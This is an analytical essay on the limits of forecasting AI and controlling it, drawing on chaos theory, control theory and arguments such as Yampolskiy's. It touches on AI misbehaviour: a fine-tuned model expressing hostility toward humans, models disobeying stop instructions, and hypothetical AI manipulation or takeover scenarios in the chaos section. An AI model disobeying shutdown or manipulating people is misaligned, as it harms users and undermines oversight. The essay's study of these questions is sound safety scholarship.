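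METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks. Either way, a forecast date that can move this far within a few months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on getting the year right.

### Why an error in one direction differs from unpredictability

Part of the error in AI forecasts may be a consistent bias that can be corrected, so these results do not show that AI progress is simply unpredictable. If one panel's dates for four AI milestones turn out to be 3, 4, 4 and 5 years too late, its average squared error is 16.5, and moving each date four years earlier reduces that to 0.5. If another panel is 4 years too late, 4 too early, 5 too late and 3 too early, its average squared error is also 16.5, but shifting all its dates equally can reduce that only to 16.25. In general, the average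 squared error is the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance (how widely the errors scatter around their average), and shifting every date equally removes only the bias.

Recent AI forecasts look more like those of the panel that was always late. Forecasters expected too little progress in the 2022 tournament, in the survey of December 2024 and on the panel Todd joined in August 2025. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025. He had given the faster trend too little weight and had misread benchmark scores, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

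Correcting for a bias only works while the bias lasts. Someone who learned from Simon and Minsky to move every AI date later would have made the forecasts of 2022 worse. Moving every date earlier now assumes that forecasters haven't already adjusted and that progress won't slow. The tendency to expect too little is itself a trend of the sort Popper distrusted. I think it is good evidence about the next year or two but very weak evidence about 2060.

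### Do AI forecasters extend the range?

AI systems have become good forecasters very quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best bots. When the answer to a question is yes, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities of yes given by the bots and the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, so the professionals gave the true outcome a probability roughly 22 per cent higher than the bots did. By summer 2026 the bots' average was −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

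The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, although the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024 and the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line* points out that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions are unlike the novel situations decision-makers ask about. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection matters for forecasts of the next century.

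None of these results shows that AI can forecast further ahead than people can. The summer questions ran from May to August 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives examples from the round before, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April. The bots have caught up with people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. They haven't existed long enough to have a record on ten-year forecasts, and asking today's models to "forecast" 1997 to 2022 wouldn't give them one, because their training data covers what happened.

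AI forecasters may help at longer distances. Tetlock and his co-authors found that averaging many people's forecasts helped most at twenty-five years, probably because individual guesses that far ahead contain so much random error. AI can produce thousands of forecasts cheaply. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the forecasters share, and adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

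Recalibration is similarly limited because it needs a large set of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Researchers compare a bot's past probabilities with what happened and fit a curve that corrects its habitual over- or underconfidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, this improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Researchers can collect enough forecasts in a season if the questions are about next month, but they would have to wait until 2050 to do the same for questions about that year.

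### Forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of goals

Nearly all the AI forecasts above concern what systems will be able to do, when, or how much money they will earn, usually within a few years. None of the scores measures how well anyone can predict how a model will behave or what goals it will pursue. Someone could forecast FrontierMath results well without being able to predict whether next year's model will follow its instructions when nobody is checking.

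People could score such forecasts in the same way. For example, before training a model, developers could ask forecasters for the probability that it will disobey an instruction to stop in more than one per cent of test runs, then train it and run the tests. The experiment with insecure code would have made a good pair of questions, because only one of its two versions led the model to express a desire to harm humans. A forecaster who gave both versions the same probability would have shown no discrimination between them, however well calibrated on other questions.

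A good record on questions like these would be the first step towards the theory Levine wants, one that predicts a system's goals from its training. But that record would cover only the model the forecasters are studying. No cases yet show whether a goal survives ten generations of successors, so forecasters of goals have no base rate to start from. Capability forecasters, by contrast, can extrapolate from years of benchmark scores, which developers are working hard to raise.

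## What chaos and complexity rule out

A better forecaster can reduce errors that come from bias or missing information. Chaos is harder to overcome, because tiny errors in measuring the present state of a chaotic system grow so fast that even a nearly perfect forecaster soon can't make useful predictions. Some writers conclude that no AI, however intelligent, could foresee or steer such systems in detail. Others argue that complexity makes AGI impossible.

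### How small errors set a prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by about the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The system may still follow exact laws, and someone who knew its present state perfectly could calculate its future. But nobody measures anything perfectly. If the first measurement has an error of ε₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is about ε₀e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when this reaches some tolerated error Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

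T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀)

The horizon grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so even a huge improvement in precision extends the horizon only slightly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through an example from a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d.

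- The ball hits the disc at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces a different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
- The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R.
- By the time the ball has travelled 5 cm to the next disc, it is off by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become at least 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc may miss it completely.

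A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre lets us predict about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, extends this to about twelve. The error grows about fivefold with each bounce, so the extra precision adds only ln(1,000,000)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6 bounces. Another millionfold improvement would add about nine more, but quantum mechanics prevents this gain because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. The forecast therefore still fails after a similar number of bounces.

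Weather forecasters have also worked hard for small gains. It took forty years for five-day forecasts to become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) guess that forecasters made this steady progress by using exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

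There may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in small features such as eddies grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Suppose a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can forecast storms seven days ahead. If errors grow twice as fast each time the scale is halved, halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days to the forecast, and halving it again adds 1.75. Infinitely many halvings would give 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. Palmer notes that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion imply such a limit. But Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that in simulations tiny disturbances affect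 even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

AI weather models can miss this limit. Palmer describes a test in which researchers made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. Small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as they should, but not in an AI model trained on past weather. Anyone relying on the AI model would have overestimated how predictable the weather is.

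### Does a limit on prediction limit what AI can do?

Heninger and Johnson apply chaos theory to superintelligence, which they define as a system with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. Some error always remains, whether from instruments, rounding, outside disturbances or quantum effects, and no amount of thinking removes all of it. A superintelligence would therefore lack the exact knowledge of every force and position that Pierre-Simon Laplace, in 1814, imagined would let an intelligence see the whole future. Because planning depends on prediction, Heninger and Johnson argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

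The argument from chaos works well against some stories about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts one in which an AI system in a box says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the next event would depend on something chaotic. An AI system also probably couldn't find the perfect words to manipulate someone by testing them on a simulation of that person's brain. According to AI Impacts, where activity among neurons is chaotic, the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold, is typically less than a second.

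The argument offers much weaker support for a general limit on what AI could achieve, because success often doesn't depend on long forecasts. AI Impacts itself points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly keep the ball away from the discs, so the twelve-bounce limit hardly affects their scores.

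A machine that could touch the ball could control its path even among the discs. Suppose that before every bounce it measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudges the ball back onto the intended path. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disc, and the machine corrects it again. If it also keeps correcting the ball's direction, the ball can follow the path for a thousand bounces, although nobody could use equally precise measurements to forecast an untouched ball beyond about three.

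This is feedback control, the method a thermostat uses, applied to a much less stable system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives the conditions for it to work. The controller must be able to influence the same things the disturbances influence, and it must act before the errors grow too large. Some unstable systems can be controlled without measurement. For example, shaking the pivot of a rigid pendulum up and down fast enough keeps the pendulum upright. But AI Impacts thinks nobody could completely control a human brain, because the controller would have to make corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and deep inside the brain.

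Averages can also remain predictable when details do not. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Boston on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Meteorologists typically run about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting points, and Palmer explains that the spread of the results shows how predictable the weather is that week. Aid agencies use the resulting probabilities to send food and medicine before a disaster, without needing to know exactly what the storm will do.

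Heninger and Johnson accept that simple chaotic systems have predictable averages, but they describe two kinds of system that are harder to predict. In some, the averages themselves change unpredictably. Others have several possible patterns of behaviour, and their starting conditions determine which one they follow. Human history could easily have both features, in which case a forecaster could not rely on averages as a climate scientist can.

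Chaos need not prevent AI systems from achieving much, since people live among the same chaotic systems and still farm, sail and run insurance companies. To show that AI could not do much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. AI Impacts does not claim this. It doubts that people helped by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, and it accepts that engineers can sometimes remove or control chaos in a system.

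### When short forecasts are enough

How much a planner loses by not seeing far ahead depends on how expensive it is to change course. The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, study this with a mathematical model. In each period a planner chooses a number X, such as a tax rate, while the best value for that period, θ, keeps changing. The planner's loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

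The first term penalizes having the wrong value, and the second penalizes changing it. Because the second term squares the change, making a change in one jump adds a larger penalty than making it in several small steps, so the planner benefits from early warning. Each period, the planner receives new forecasts for all future periods.

The best policy is to set X to a weighted average of its previous value and the forecasts, with less weight on forecasts of more distant periods. When α is 3, the penalty for changing X is so large that the planner follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ. Even then, if the planner values each period at 95 per cent of the one before, each forecast gets only about 55 per cent of the weight of the forecast for the period before it, and a forecast ten periods ahead gets about a quarter of one per cent of the weight of the forecast for the present.

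Millner and Heyen also asked how the planner would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between near and distant periods. The planner put most of it into the next one to four periods and very little into anything more than ten periods away, even when change was expensive and the distant future was much more uncertain. A poor long-range forecast does limited damage if a better forecast of the same event will arrive while the planner can still act on it.

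This is encouraging for people who must respond to AI without knowing where it will lead. A town that adjusts its schools and training schemes as new systems appear fits the model fairly well. A government or a leading AI company fits it badly, because the model assumes that the planner's own actions don't affect θ. The model also doesn't cover decisions that nobody can revise. The American Economic Association gives the example of a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the weather is bad. A decision that leads to lock-in is similar, but the farmer can choose again the next season, while the people who make the lock-in decision may never get another chance.

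### The argument that complexity makes AGI impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a human being. Put simply, their argument is:

1. AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
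2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, with mathematics ruling out the one as physics rules out the other. Chaos is only part of their case. In their account, a complex system has seven features:

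- Its boundaries and the kinds of parts it contains change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and a part's function can change.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- Averages over its possible states don't reveal the path it will take through them.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing.
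- It is chaotic.

A model that fits such a system today may therefore fail tomorrow, even with excellent measurements, because the system has become a different one.

The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that in step 4 Landgrebe and Smith confuse what nobody knows how to do with what nobody could ever do. They examine the existing kinds of mathematical model and find them inadequate. A proof of impossibility would have to cover every possible kind, usually by showing that an adequate model would lead to a contradiction, and they offer no such proof. They appeal instead to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary advance in mathematics would never come. Rapaport answers that people before Newton could have been just as pessimistic about understanding physics. He also notes that the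 textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite explicitly rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such an exact model. People act on incomplete models of the world all the time. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough, even if it fell short of the standard Landgrebe and Smith set, which is the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are nowhere near that standard. Human intelligence also varies, so there is no one standard brain to copy, and an artificial system only has to fall within the human range. Similarly, a computer model that can't predict where a particular hurricane will reach land can still produce simulated hurricanes that behave like real ones.

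It isn't clear that complexity separates brains from computers either. A neural network's weights keep changing during training, and a small difference early on can lead to a different result. Software can therefore have at least some of the seven features.

Progress since the book appeared has weakened step 2 the most. AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, and nobody emulated a brain to build them. Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation, but people now talk to such networks about almost anything.

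Nothing has strictly refuted their conclusion, because no existing system counts as AGI. But anyone who still defends it has to explain which tasks AI will remain unable to do, and why complexity should prevent AI from doing them when it didn't prevent AI from holding conversations or doing mathematics.

A modest version of steps 4 and 5 still holds. Nobody can predict in detail what a particular brain or stock market will do, and recent AI systems haven't changed that. Developers didn't need such predictions to build capable systems. But they can't predict in detail what their own models will do either, which makes those models harder to control. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about complex systems, their argument is a better reason to doubt that anyone could foresee everything a particular AGI would do than to doubt that anyone could build one.

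### Chaotic details and stable goals

A system can have stable goals even if its behaviour is unpredictable, because many different sequences of choices can promote the same outcome. A strong chess engine still beats a weak opponent who can't foresee its moves. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a different word early in an answer can change every sentence after it, but a model that is good at arithmetic will still add the numbers correctly.

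In these cases, forecasts of the details get worse, but the forecast of the outcome remains good. Pursuing a goal is a kind of feedback. After each move, the chess engine evaluates the new position and chooses again, which corrects most differences that might have led away from a win. Chaos in a system's surroundings or internal workings therefore doesn't cause goal drift by itself. The goal may change when a disturbance alters the part of the system that makes the corrections, as further training can.

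Chaos might also matter earlier, while training is forming the goal. If training has several possible end states, as in the second of Heninger and Johnson's harder cases, two almost identical runs could produce models with different goals, each stable afterwards. The insecure code experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers changed the requests deliberately and Marks and colleagues could explain the effect. Developers could look for chaos by training the same model many times from slightly different random starting weights and comparing what the finished models promote.

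Even if every AI system kept its goal, a civilisation of many such systems could be chaotic. AI Impacts gives the example of a double pendulum. A single pendulum swings regularly, but with a second one hung from its end, the pair can move chaotically. Experimenters have found something similar in connected nerve cells from guinea pigs. AI systems with fixed goals might trade, bargain and compete in ways that make it impossible to forecast which of them will become powerful, even for an observer who knows every system's goal.

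Connecting systems can also make them less chaotic. AI Impacts describes nerve cells that are chaotic alone but stop being chaotic when they join a network. The result depends largely on how the parts interact, which people can sometimes design. Drivers who all know where they are going can still produce stop-and-go waves and chaotic traffic flow, so engineers design roads to keep traffic moving smoothly. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a similar reason to reduce chaos, because a more predictable world is easier to plan for. An institution that controlled most AI systems could impose rules on how they interact, whereas many independent owners would first have to agree on those rules.

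## When possible control is not practical control

No known law of physics prevents a machine from pursuing one goal for a million years. It is tempting to conclude that people can control AI, since engineers have often ended up doing what nature allows. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. No law of physics forbids an AI system from keeping the same goal for as long as it runs.
2. With enough knowledge, people can achieve anything that no law of physics forbids.
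3. Therefore, with enough knowledge, people can keep an AI system's goal fixed.
4. Therefore people can control AI.

The physicist David Deutsch defends the strongest version of step 2. In/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) reproduces a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he divides all conceivable physical transformations into those forbidden by the laws of nature and those that are "achievable given the right knowledge". Deutsch thinks there is no third category, because if a permitted transformation could not be achieved no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and the explanation of that regularity would itself be a law forbidding the transformation.

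Even if Deutsch is right, step 4 doesn't follow, because it drops the words "with enough knowledge". In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. He treats a lack of knowledge or wealth as only a "parochial" obstacle, and accepts that a possible task may never be performed. This definition suits physics, but someone who has to control an AI system next year will face mostly parochial obstacles.

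A defender could reply that the passage in the book covers transformations "to be performed in a given time with given resources". Fixing the goals of one company's models by 2030, with its present staff, is a transformation of that kind. If no law of nature forbids it, the staff could do it given the right knowledge. But they would need that knowledge before 2030, and finding it takes time. In 1900, patients died of infections that penicillin could have cured. The mould that makes penicillin already existed, but nobody knew how to make the drug.

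Another reason for caution is Deutsch's guess that nobody could program human beings to carry out arbitrary instructions indefinitely, because they may stop wanting to. If AGI turned out to be as creative as Deutsch thinks people are, the same doubt would apply to it. Deutsch also discusses the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they decayed. They needed more than a blueprint to preserve the ship. They also had to pass on ideas that led each generation to continue the repairs and reject rival ideas. An AI system's stored weights are like the blueprint, so keeping them may not be enough to preserve its goals.

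### Four things that "can" may mean

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "can", which covers at least four different claims. One example is the statement that people can deflect an asteroid.

- **It is physically possible.** No law of nature forbids it.
- **It is technologically feasible.** Engineers have methods that work or could develop them. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.
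- **An actual controller can achieve it in time.** A particular space agency has the rockets, measurements and money to deflect a particular asteroid before it arrives. With five days' warning, no agency could.
- **Somebody is likely to do it.** With fifty years' warning, governments might still argue about the bill until it was too late.

The argument about AI starts from what is physically possible, but its conclusion sounds like a claim about what actual controllers can do. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems, shows how much the two can differ.

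### A system that passes Kalman's test

In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain the standard test for this, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1963. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and simply add up. Such a system obeys the equation

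x′ = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of N numbers that describe the system's state, x′ is their rate of change and u is the controller's input. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and B describes which variables the input acts on directly. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the system directly, AB those it reaches through one link, and so on.

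Some simple systems cannot be fully controlled. For example, an input might act on one variable, which drives two others that change only in response to it. If all three variables start at zero, the two driven variables stay in a fixed ratio, so no input can change one without changing the other.

The following system passes:

x₁′ = u  
x₂′ = e·x₁

The controller pushes x₁, and x₁ moves x₂ through a link of strength e. B is (1, 0) and AB is (0, e). These vectors are linearly independent whenever e is not zero, so the system passes Kalman's test whether e is 1 or 0.001.

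The effort required is very different. Engineers usually measure it by the control energy, the integral of u² over time. This corresponds to physical energy in some electrical and mechanical systems and is a more general measure of effort in others. Suppose the controller has to move x₂ from 0 to 1 in one unit of time, with x₁ at zero at the start and the end.

- x₂ changes at the rate e·x₁, so x₁ must average 1/e over the period.
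- x₁ has to return to zero, so the forward and backward pushes must cancel.
- The cheapest input that meets both conditions is u = (6 − 12t)/e. It starts with a strong forward push, weakens steadily and ends with an equally strong backward push.
- Its energy is the integral of (6 − 12t)²/e² from 0 to 1, which is 12/e².

The move takes a control energy of 12 when e = 1, but 12 million when e = 0.001. In the second case, x₁ has to rise to 1,500 along the way to shift x₂ by 1, and a controller whose strongest push is 1,000 can't make the move in the time allowed. The control must also be precise. If the controller pushes one per cent too hard during the first half, x₁ ends at 15 instead of zero, and x₂ keeps drifting.

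The control effort required falls quickly as the controller gets more time. With T units of time, it is 12/(e²T³), so a move that requires 12 million units of effort when T = 1 requires only 12 when T = 100. Whether anyone can control this system in practice therefore depends on the deadline, which Kalman's test does not consider.

### How Chen and colleagues measured practical control

For larger systems, engineers calculate the energy needed for control from a matrix called the controllability Gramian, W, which adds up how far the input can push the system in each direction over the available time. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) gives the least energy that takes the system from zero to a state x as xᵀW⁻¹x. In the example with two variables, W has the rows (1, e/2) and (e/2, e²/3). The least energy is 4 for moving x₁ by one unit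 while x₂ ends at zero, and 12/e² for moving x₂ by one unit while x₁ ends at zero.

The condition number of the Gramian is the input energy needed to move the system in the hardest direction divided by the energy needed in the easiest. When e is 0.001, it is about 12 million. It also indicates how much calculating the input can magnify small measurement or rounding errors. If the computer's rounding error is 10⁻¹⁶ and the system must end within 10⁻⁴ of the target, the condition number must be no more than about 10¹².

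In *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015), Chen, Wang and colleagues used this limit to define practical controllability. They generated random networks, used a standard method to find the smallest set of inputs that made each one controllable in theory, and checked how often the condition number stayed below the threshold. It rarely did in the kinds of network that needed the fewest inputs. Among random networks of 100 nodes, only about one in ten passed at the worst point when nodes averaged four links, and almost none did when they averaged six or eight. More precise arithmetic allowed only a few of the failing networks to pass.

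This happens because a small set of inputs has to act through long chains of nodes, and the energy required grows exponentially with chain length. Even a simple one-way chain of more than seven nodes exceeded a threshold of 10¹². Chen and colleagues also examined 18 real networks that earlier work had declared controllable and found that 15 were not controllable in practice.

Their remedy was to add inputs. Adding one near the middle of a long chain splits it into two shorter ones, which in their example cut the energy needed for control by nearly seven orders of magnitude. With enough extra inputs, 17 of the 18 real networks became practically controllable.

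Three journals turned this paper down, but its main results appeared in two later papers. *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis of chains and reported that 15 of 17 real networks needed unrealistic amounts of energy. *Physical controllability of complex networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) kept the precision threshold and the near-zero success rates but changed the name to "physical controllability".

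### Effort against the number of control points

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo had already proved a trade-off of this kind in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013). In one example, a controller acts on the first node of a chain, and each node passes on half its value at every step. The chain is controllable at any length, but the energy needed to reach the hardest target of unit size is 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n nodes. That is 256 for five nodes, about 262,000 for ten and about 275 billion for twenty.

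More generally, they showed that if a stable network with symmetric links grows while the number of control nodes stays the same, the energy needed to control it grows exponentially. To keep the energy constant, the controller has to add control nodes in proportion to the size of the network. If AI systems and their users formed such a network, a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors would soon gain little by doubling the inspectors' effort.

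Some large networks are easier to control. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, describe a ring of nodes whose influence on one another is stronger in one direction than the other. With suitable weights, a controller can steer the whole ring from a single node, and the energy needed stays bounded however large the ring becomes. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, found that networks are hard to control when all their nodes have similar importance. An organisation with a clear chain of command might therefore be easier to steer than a community of equals, though neither is a linear network.

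The energy needed also depends on where the inputs are placed. Ballotta and colleagues summarise work on models of the brain with 90 regions. With any isolated regions left out, a controller could in theory steer each network from one region, but the energy required varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. Controlling a well-chosen tenth of the regions worked about as well as controlling all 90. *Input node placement restricting the longest control chain* likewise reports energy savings of orders of magnitude over placing the same number of inputs at random.

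Finding the right places to apply control can be very hard. Ballotta and colleagues explain that a simple step-by-step method does fairly well at finding a small set of inputs that can take a network to every state. But under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can reliably come close to the smallest set that reaches one particular state, so a solution may exist but take too long to find.

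### Ashby's law and the need to see what is happening

A controller also needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formalized this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose there are D kinds of disturbance, the controller has R possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each kind of disturbance. The controller then can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With a hundred kinds of disturbance, a controller with ten responses can't get below ten outcomes, and it would need at least a hundred responses to hold the system to one.

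A thermostat obeys this law, even though it has only two responses and keeps a room at 20°C in all kinds of weather. Wind, frost and an open window all cool the room, so they count as one kind of disturbance under this law. The thermostat can also turn the heating on or off every few minutes, which allows an enormous number of different heating patterns over a day.

The same conditions matter for AI. Suppose a company can respond to misbehaviour only by withdrawing the model. That may be enough if all misbehaviour develops slowly and the company notices it early, but not if an agent can do lasting damage in many different ways within an hour. The company could use other AI systems as monitors with a wider range of responses, but it would then have to control those too.

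Extra responses are useless if the controller can't tell which one to use. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its state. In the example with two variables, a controller that measures only x₁ can't determine the starting value of x₂, because x₂ doesn't affect x₁. A controller that measures only x₂ can infer x₁ from how fast x₂ changes, but it has to divide by e. If e is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 in the estimate of x₁.

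In the symmetric networks that Yan and colleagues studied, a controller that measures the same nodes it drives is least accurate at measuring the directions that take the most energy to control. Proofs that no general method can verify advanced AI raise a separate problem, because they apply even if measurements are perfect.

### Are AI systems or societies like these networks?

Most of these results concern linear systems, and neither AI models nor societies are linear. Yan and colleagues note that a linear model can describe a nonlinear system close to equilibrium, where small changes have roughly proportional effects. A large change in an AI model or a society may fall well outside that range. Trade-offs between accuracy and effort also appear in nonlinear networks. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) reports that one method, which acts on pairs of nodes, had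 no settings that were accurate without requiring too much effort when the links between nodes were weak.

An AI model is in one respect much easier to control than the networks above, because its developer can change every weight directly. Yan and colleagues found that when every node has its own input, the energy needed to move a network in even the hardest direction grows more slowly than the network. The developer also has full knowledge of the three things that Liu and Barabási say a controller generally needs: an accurate wiring diagram, a description of how the parts interact and the values of the system's parameters. For human cells, by contrast, Liu and Barabási estimated in 2015 that biologists had mapped less than 20 per cent of the potential interactions between proteins.

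The developer can't read a goal off the weights or calculate which weights would produce a chosen goal. In the experiment with insecure code, the researchers could set every number in the model, yet it developed a hostile disposition that the coding task did not call for. The exponential energy requirements therefore have little bearing on changing a model's weights. Possible control still differs from practical control here, because being able to set the weights to any values doesn't help much if nobody knows which values to choose.

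Societies have nearly the opposite problem. Governments can act directly on only a small part of a society, and nobody has a full map of who influences whom. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) says social networks are even harder to model accurately than brains, partly because people behave strategically. It adds that ethical and practical limits often rule out the repeated large-scale trials that would show whether an intervention works. Unlike the variables in Kalman's equation, people also change their behaviour based on what they expect the controller to do. If a government announces that it will inspect every data centre above a certain size, some companies will build smaller ones.

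### Controlling less, and building for control

One good reply is that practical control doesn't require controllability in Kalman's sense, the ability to take a system from any state to any other. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without setting the position of every air molecule. In *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks*, Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017) kept the number of inputs constant and found that the energy required fell exponentially as they reduced the number of target nodes. Yan and colleagues add that many complex systems, such as the networks that regulate genes, need to work in only a few dimensions. The large amount of energy needed to push a system in other directions may even protect it from undesirable states.

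Holding a system near a good state can also take much less energy than bringing it there from far away, because the energy grows with the square of the distance. In the example with e = 0.001, moving x₂ by a whole unit in one unit of time takes 12 million units of energy, but correcting a shift of 0.001 takes only 12. This favours developers who start with a system whose goals are nearly right and correct small changes early. They still have to check that the system can stay in the state they want, which matters more for preserving its goals than whether it can reach that state. Kalman's test doesn't show whether a system can stay in a state. A controller can bring x₁ to 5 and x₂ to 0, for instance, but can't keep them there, because x₂ starts to move whenever x₁ isn't zero.

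A controller may also be able to redesign the system. Raising e from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the energy needed for the original move from 12 million to 1,200. Chen and colleagues similarly changed the system by adding inputs. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that networks made of clusters may be easier to control, because with enough control nodes the energy depends only on the clusters and on how strongly they affect one another. AI developers could in the same way divide a large task among several systems, limit what the systems can send one another and monitor each one. Finnveden and colleagues also rely on design, not just physics, when they argue that AGI could make institutions last.

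This reply makes practical control of AI much more plausible than the results on random networks suggest, but it has its own conditions. The controller must be able to measure the few features it wants to keep within bounds, and a model's output is much easier to measure than its goal. Each added input gives intruders another way in. The controller also needs the authority to make the changes. A company can redesign its own models, but if hundreds of companies and governments run their own agents, someone must persuade or compel each of them to accept the extra inputs before the systems are too widespread to change.

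## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be verified or controlled

Better measurements and more control points would not help if control of advanced AI were logically impossible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest case that it is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that nobody can guarantee both safety and control. Control here means deciding what happens, and he distinguishes four kinds by how a self-driving car would respond to "Please stop the car!"

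- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

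Yampolskiy argues that each kind of control fails. Explicit control leads to a paradox, because an AI system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the AI decides everything, so people have no control. The AI might try to do what people would want if they were wiser, but Yampolskiy objects that those wiser people would have different values from ours, so the AI would be serving them instead of us. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between explicit and delegated control, and guarantee neither safety nor control.

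### How much of this is proof?

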